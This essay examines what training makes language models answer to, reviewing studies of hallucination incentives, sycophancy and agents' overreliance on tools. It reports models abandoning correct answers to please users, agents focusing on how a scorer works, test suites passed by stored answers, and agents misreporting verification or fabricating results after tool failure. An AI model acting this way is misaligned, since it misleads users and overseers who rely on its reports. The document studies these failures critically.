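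Texts carry information about rivers and cities because their writers live among them, and a model trained on the texts picks up some of this information. Fine-tuning can then meet the second condition. If a company rewards accurate answers, the states that help a model say where Paris is will persist because they carry information about its location. If such a state leads the model to put Paris on the Thames, it has failed at its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about training on prediction alone, but think it may be enough in narrow domains. Some models trained only to predict the moves in a board game have states that encode the position of the pieces and affect which moves the models predict.

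Here the deference comes from training, and what the state means does not depend on anyone reading the output afterwards. A comment below the post objects that people still judge what counts as success, as they do when they tune a simple feedback controller. They do, but parents also choose much of what they reward in a child, and it doesn't follow that the child's words have meaning only for the parents.

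But raters may reward their own mistakes, like the company with the mislabelled tomatoes. If we found that a model's state persisted because it carried information about the raters' beliefs, that would count against the claim that it represents the facts. Finding information about cities in a model's states is also not enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that researchers can sometimes extract information that the model doesn't robustly use.

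### Sight, speech and action

Many models now take in images and sound as well as text, and some control robots. Bender and Koller's argument was about learners that have only the forms of words, so it would need changing if the octopus had a camera on the beach and could match signals to the sight of a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sight is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. An image reaches the model as more numbers, and without the right training the model may represent only patterns among pixels. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that such a model still has only mediated access to the world. But light and eyes mediate people's access to the world too, so this objection can't be decisive.

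Speech makes less difference. A recording of the word "bat" is no closer to either kind of bat than the printed word is, though a recording might also catch a dog barking just after someone says "dog". On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, reference requires neither sight nor speech, as the example of Izzy shows, but a model that talked with people all day might have a better claim to belong to their community. For Piantadosi and Hill, pictures and sounds would give a word's role more connections without making reference any more important.

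A robot's body gives the word "here" a place to refer to, which answers one of Baggio and Murphy's objections but does not meet their demand for intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could similarly say that a body leaves their objection unanswered. They argue that nothing in a model's vectors shows whether they encode language, proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and more kinds of input would only add more vectors.

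Coelho Mollo and Millière give action the most weight. They say a language model gains nothing from sending commands to a separate program that moves a robot's arm. But engineers train newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, on images, instructions, and the robot's posture and movements together. Some of the states in these systems persist because they help the robot produce the right result. If the robot reaches for a cup and misses, a state that located the cup too far to the left is wrong because of where the cup is, regardless of what anyone has written about it.

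Nunes and Antunes ask for something closer to deference by the machine itself. They mention Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that had sensors, made plans and carried them out. Its programmers had worked out in advance how its symbols corresponded to the things around it, so the meaning came from the programmers. Nunes and Antunes want a machine to learn those connections from its own experience, guided by its goals, though they allow that its designers may have set those goals.

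Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's internal states have contents unlike any human concept. Prediction and reward shaped those states, and may not have produced the categories people use. In that case, the word "Paris" in a model's output might refer to the city, because human speakers have always used it that way, while the internal state that produced the word tracked something else.

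## What training makes a language model answer to

Suppose a museum that used to open at nine now opens at ten, and a company training a language model to answer visitors' questions has to decide what to check the model's answers against. It could use guidebooks, but most still list the old hours. It could pay people to rate the answers, but some may remember the old hours. It could write a program that marks each answer against a key, but someone compiled the key last year, so it may be out of date too. Or it could let the model schedule a delivery van and reward it when the museum accepts the parcel. A delivery scheduled for half past nine would then fail because the museum is still closed.

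Training can correct a model's answers against four kinds of authority: recorded text, a human rater, an automatic checker, or the world itself. Companies usually combine several of them. Training makes the model's answers agree better with whichever ones the company uses. If the guidebooks, the raters and the answer key all give an outdated opening time of nine for a museum, training on them makes the model more confident that the museum opens at nine.

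### Recorded text

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out that the training text contains errors and biases and stops at a cutoff date. The museum's new hours may have been published after that date.

The text also supplies the model's categories. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, says that language models "are handed the world on a silver platter" in the form of human writing. People have already divided the world into museums, visitors and opening times. If the museum's galleries open at different hours, "the opening time" is a poor category, but a model that learns to predict guidebooks will get better at using it.

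Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that training on accurate text does not guarantee an accurate model. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so a model can learn it only if it appears in the training text.

The proof uses an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample of text occur only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be missing from the sample. A model that imitates the text will give dates for those people too, and nearly all of them will be wrong. It could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would predict the text badly, because the text contains dates.

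Let s be the share of training examples whose question occurs only once with an answer, E the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N the number of training examples, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from frequencies in the text. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the model's error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 0.2, N is a billion and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.005, or about 19 per cent. The formula does not imply a high error rate for capital cities, which appear often in the text, and models rarely get them wrong.

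The result shows that a model can be wrong about the world even when all the text it learned from is right, because pretraining rewards it for producing similar text. The result applies to pretraining, and later training can teach a model to admit ignorance.

### Raters and mistaken users

During fine-tuning, a rater who remembers the museum's old hours will reward the outdated answer, nine. *A practical risk framework* attributes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them, to this stage.

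*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants rated agreeable answers as better, trusted agreeable models more, and thought those models less biased. If a company's raters have the same preferences, training will reward agreement with users who are wrong. The paper also cites 2025 research on medical and mathematical questions, in which researchers classed 58.2 per cent of cases as sycophantic. But the models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases, about a quarter of those classed as sycophantic.

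Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, designed a test that can distinguish a model correcting itself from one giving in to the user. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each conversation contained a question, an answer (usually the model's own), a line from a user and a request to answer again. A matching conversation left out the user's line, so the difference between the two measured its effect.

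Some of the lines stated the opposite view, while others only challenged the answer. On 240 short moral stories, the two kinds of line often swayed different models. When a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without the line, but a mild challenge added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge added 21.7 points and the opposing view added 13.1.

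A model could also reverse a verdict it had given consistently. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 preliminary trials, but called it wrong after a user disagreed. Huang and Zhang do not assume that moral stories have known right answers, so this result cannot show whether the change was an improvement.

They therefore also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, which required tracking two counters through many rounds of a fixed rule and determining whether one of them ended above some number. When a user confidently stated the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 percentage points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. In one conversation, it had correctly worked through 54 rounds. After the user disagreed, it wrote that it was recalculating, but showed no calculation and gave a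 wrong total. When it replied to this kind of challenge without showing any working, it switched to the user's answer 98 per cent of the time.

In these cases Haiku deferred to the user on a question the user's opinion could not settle. The experiment used finished models, so it does not show whether raters, pretraining or something else made Haiku do this.

### What an automatic checker rewards

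A checker's result does not depend on what people want to hear, but it can only check what somebody has specified. A proof verifier, for example, tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by permitted rules. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a theorem about even numbers greater than two, but mistakenly writes a statement about even numbers that are both greater than two and less than two. No such numbers exist, so any statement about all of them is trivially true, and the verifier will correctly accept a proof of it even though it is not the theorem the mathematician wanted.

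A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If the suite for a program that recognises primes tests only 7, 38 and 41, a program that stores those three answers will pass, even though it may classify 39 as prime. Training a model to pass these tests does not reward it for writing a program that recognises primes over one that stores the answers, so someone has to notice the gap and add more tests.

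Answer keys create a subtler problem, because the marking scheme affects whether guessing improves a model's score. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Companies use test scores to choose training data and methods, so the marking scheme can influence a model even if the model is never trained on that test.

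Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability p of being right. If a wrong answer costs nothing, the expected score for answering is p, while the score for silence is zero. Guessing therefore pays however unlikely the guess is to be right. Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the examiner chooses. The expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as two.) A model that is 60 per cent confident that the museum opens at ten can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for saying so, and should admit that it doesn't know. If it were 80 per cent confident, it could expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

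Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper tests how a method for reducing errors scores under the usual marking scheme. A model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined to answer. The paper reports scores with no penalty for errors and with a one-point penalty, and the difference between them is the share of wrong answers.

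| Model | Right, normal method | Wrong, normal method | Right, comparing two answers | Wrong, comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5's errors fell from 44 to 14 per cent, but a company that judged the method only by the number of right answers would reject it. The method does not catch every error, because two answers from the same model may agree even when both are wrong.

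Kalai and colleagues then added the marking scheme to each question. The models adjusted to this stated standard, declining more often as the penalty for errors rose, but they overestimated how often they were right and still answered too many questions. With penalties of three and nine points, all four would have scored better by declining every question, except when they also compared two answers.

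A system may also focus on the checker. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents in an evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how its scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. An agent with that aim still needs true beliefs, since it can be wrong about the scorer. But its assigned task matters only to the extent that the scorer can detect whether the agent has done it. Like the agents that rewrite their own observations, it can have accurate beliefs about its surroundings and still pursue a score that no longer reflects what its designers wanted.

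A system can satisfy a check without any such aim if it misunderstands what the check covers. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task in which Gemini 3 Flash had to assess conflicting evidence. The model called a verification tool that could not judge whether the evidence was spatially plausible, then reported that the timestamps were verified and "in full alignment". The timestamps may have been correct, but they did not show whether the evidence was spatially plausible.

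### Reports from tools

The van at the locked door has encountered the fact directly. Most language models instead get information about the world through tools, such as search engines and programs that run code. A tool's output is another report, which can be wrong. If a search for the museum returns an old guidebook, a model that relies on it will still output nine.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results. In one experiment, the models could search the web to answer factual questions. The researchers replaced the right answer in the search results with one that had once been true or was easily confused with it, such as the name of a former German chancellor. The models repeated the false answer in 68.0 per cent of cases. They still repeated absurd replacements, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, in 12.6 per cent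 of cases.

It is often sensible to trust a search result over one's memory, since facts such as who is chancellor can change. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without searching. When given the plausible false results, models replaced their right answers with false ones 56.4 per cent of the time. Without searching, all 14 models answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that cannot go out of date, but several answered Albert II after searching.

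The researchers also gave the models 300 arithmetic problems and altered the numbers returned by a tool for running code. When the alterations were fairly small, the models adopted the false result on 33.5 per cent of the problems they could get right alone. A person might also trust a faulty calculator that had always worked before, but the models accepted a wrong number from the tool much more often than the same number from a user. Their deference therefore depended partly on where the number came from, which has no bearing on whether the sum is right.

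A model may follow a tool even when it has better evidence. In an experiment in *ToolGate* (2026), a model received a picture containing an object and a line of text reporting that a detector had not found it. The model gave a probability of only 0.142 that the object was visible, although it was almost certain when the text agreed with the picture. An instruction to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised the probability to only 0.461.

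Models notice a tool's failure much more often when the tool returns an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool returned such an error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent successes may have been false alarms. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly reports that agents were honest about failures they were told of, and invented results mostly when nothing in their input showed that a tool had failed.

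Bickhard's account of error helps explain why the wrong value is harder to catch than an explicit error. The wrong value is plausible, so it doesn't break the expected pattern as an explicit error would. The program with its thermometer in the sun had the same problem.

### Learning from experiments

Scientists deliberately check one result against another. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models do so when they carry out research. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required an agent to follow a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required it to form and test a hypothesis, for example by adding chemicals to a simulated solution to identify its ions.

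The researchers classified the steps in each record as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, updating a belief and so on. In 68 per cent of the records, an agent obtained a result and went on without using it. Agents revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26 per cent of the records, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7 per cent.

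Ignoring evidence is sometimes harmless. A person following a recipe may read a thermometer without changing any belief, and agents ignored evidence most often, in 82 per cent of records, in tasks with a set procedure. But they also ignored it in 60 per cent of records from tasks that depended on testing hypotheses. If an agent adds a chemical and the predicted solid doesn't form, the result should count against its hypothesis.

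The researchers also showed agents parts of earlier successful attempts. Seeing one or two steps improved their results on a procedural task, but on the tasks that required hypotheses, agents improved only after seeing nearly the whole solution. This suggests that a few examples of good reasoning did not teach them to test their own ideas.

The percentages warrant caution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since overtaken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling, so it judged some of its own work. And an agent might revise a belief without recording the change. Still, the study addresses deference more directly than a count of right answers would, because an agent can identify an ion correctly by luck, and its record will then show that the experiment had no influence on its answer.

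### Better instructions and self-correction

Changing the instructions reduces several of these weaknesses. Yang and colleagues found that telling models to verify tool results made them repeat fewer false answers with all three kinds of tool tested, while largely preserving accuracy when the results were right. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a policy for reporting evidence was associated with far fewer unsupported claims after a tool had failed. Stating the penalty for errors also made models decline more questions.

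These changes improve the deference that designers specify. People decided that the tool might be wrong, what would count as evidence and how heavily to penalize a mistake. The result can be very useful, as a second sensor on an engine is, but it does not show that a model would have questioned the tool without the instruction.

Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems provide better evidence about the system's own deference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to disagreement differently from Haiku. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Sonnet was 51.1 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. After a mild challenge, the difference was 65.2 points. Sonnet showed numerical working in 15 per cent of its replies when unchallenged, and in 70 to 91 per cent after four of the six civil forms of disagreement. Between 84.6 and 94.1 per cent of the replies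 with working ended with the right answer.

The user who stated an opinion gave no calculation. Sonnet did the calculation and usually followed its result, whether or not that pleased the user. It treated its earlier answer as what needed correcting, a modest requirement that the dog at the oak tree also seems to meet.

Huang and Zhang tested this further by replacing Sonnet's answer with a full derivation of their own, which was either correct or contained an error in one round. After the two kinds of challenge for which they give figures, Sonnet corrected the faulty derivation in 57 and 38 per cent of its replies, but abandoned the correct one in only 6 and 4 per cent, so it was responding to more than the challenge. However, Sonnet was more likely to keep a wrong answer when it came with a faulty derivation than when it was a number alone, and it was uncertain whether a correct derivation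 helped Sonnet keep a right answer on new problems.

The evidence is narrow in other ways. Sonnet rarely showed a recalculation until somebody disagreed. A model can also check arithmetic by working through the symbols again, but it cannot learn that way that the museum has changed its hours. For that, it has to look for evidence outside its own text and correct what it has written if the evidence contradicts it.

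Sonnet may recalculate only because its training rewarded right answers, but the origin of the habit does not settle whether Sonnet now uses it to correct itself. The same is true of a child whose parents correct her. It matters more whether Sonnet would still recalculate when a user, a tool or a scorer favoured the wrong answer. It did so when users favoured the wrong answer, at least on these problems.

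Mitchell would not be persuaded, because she thinks chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, since they have no "self" for which anything is at stake. She presents this as her opinion and offers no test of it. Sonnet's behaviour does not refute her, since a system with nothing at stake could still check a sum. But her view does not explain why Sonnet followed the calculation while Haiku followed the user, because she thinks neither has anything at stake. Researchers can study what a model treats as an authority without first settling whether anything matters to it.

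In a small domain, Sonnet sometimes finds its own state wrong and corrects it. If that is all a system needs for its deference to be its own, Sonnet qualifies in that domain. If the system must meet all of Smith's conditions for judgment, including caring about the truth, these experiments do not establish that Sonnet does.

Other results fit Mitchell's view better. In some of the reasoning that Yang and colleagues examined, a model questioned a tool's result and stated the right answer, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. Similarly, in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving around simple grid worlds and found that information about the agents' situation was often easier to recover from their reports and internal states than from their actions. In such cases the system seems to have the information it needs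 to avoid the mistake but does not act on it.

The model behaved like the man who noticed that the bank's letter contradicted his idea of his balance and put the letter in a drawer. But we can't conclude that the model shares his indifference. Training may have given it a strong habit of passing on whatever its tools return, which could be hard to overcome even for a system that did care. A more telling experiment would let a model earn a reward for an answer, then discover that the answer was wrong, and test whether it reports the error when doing so means it will lose the reward.
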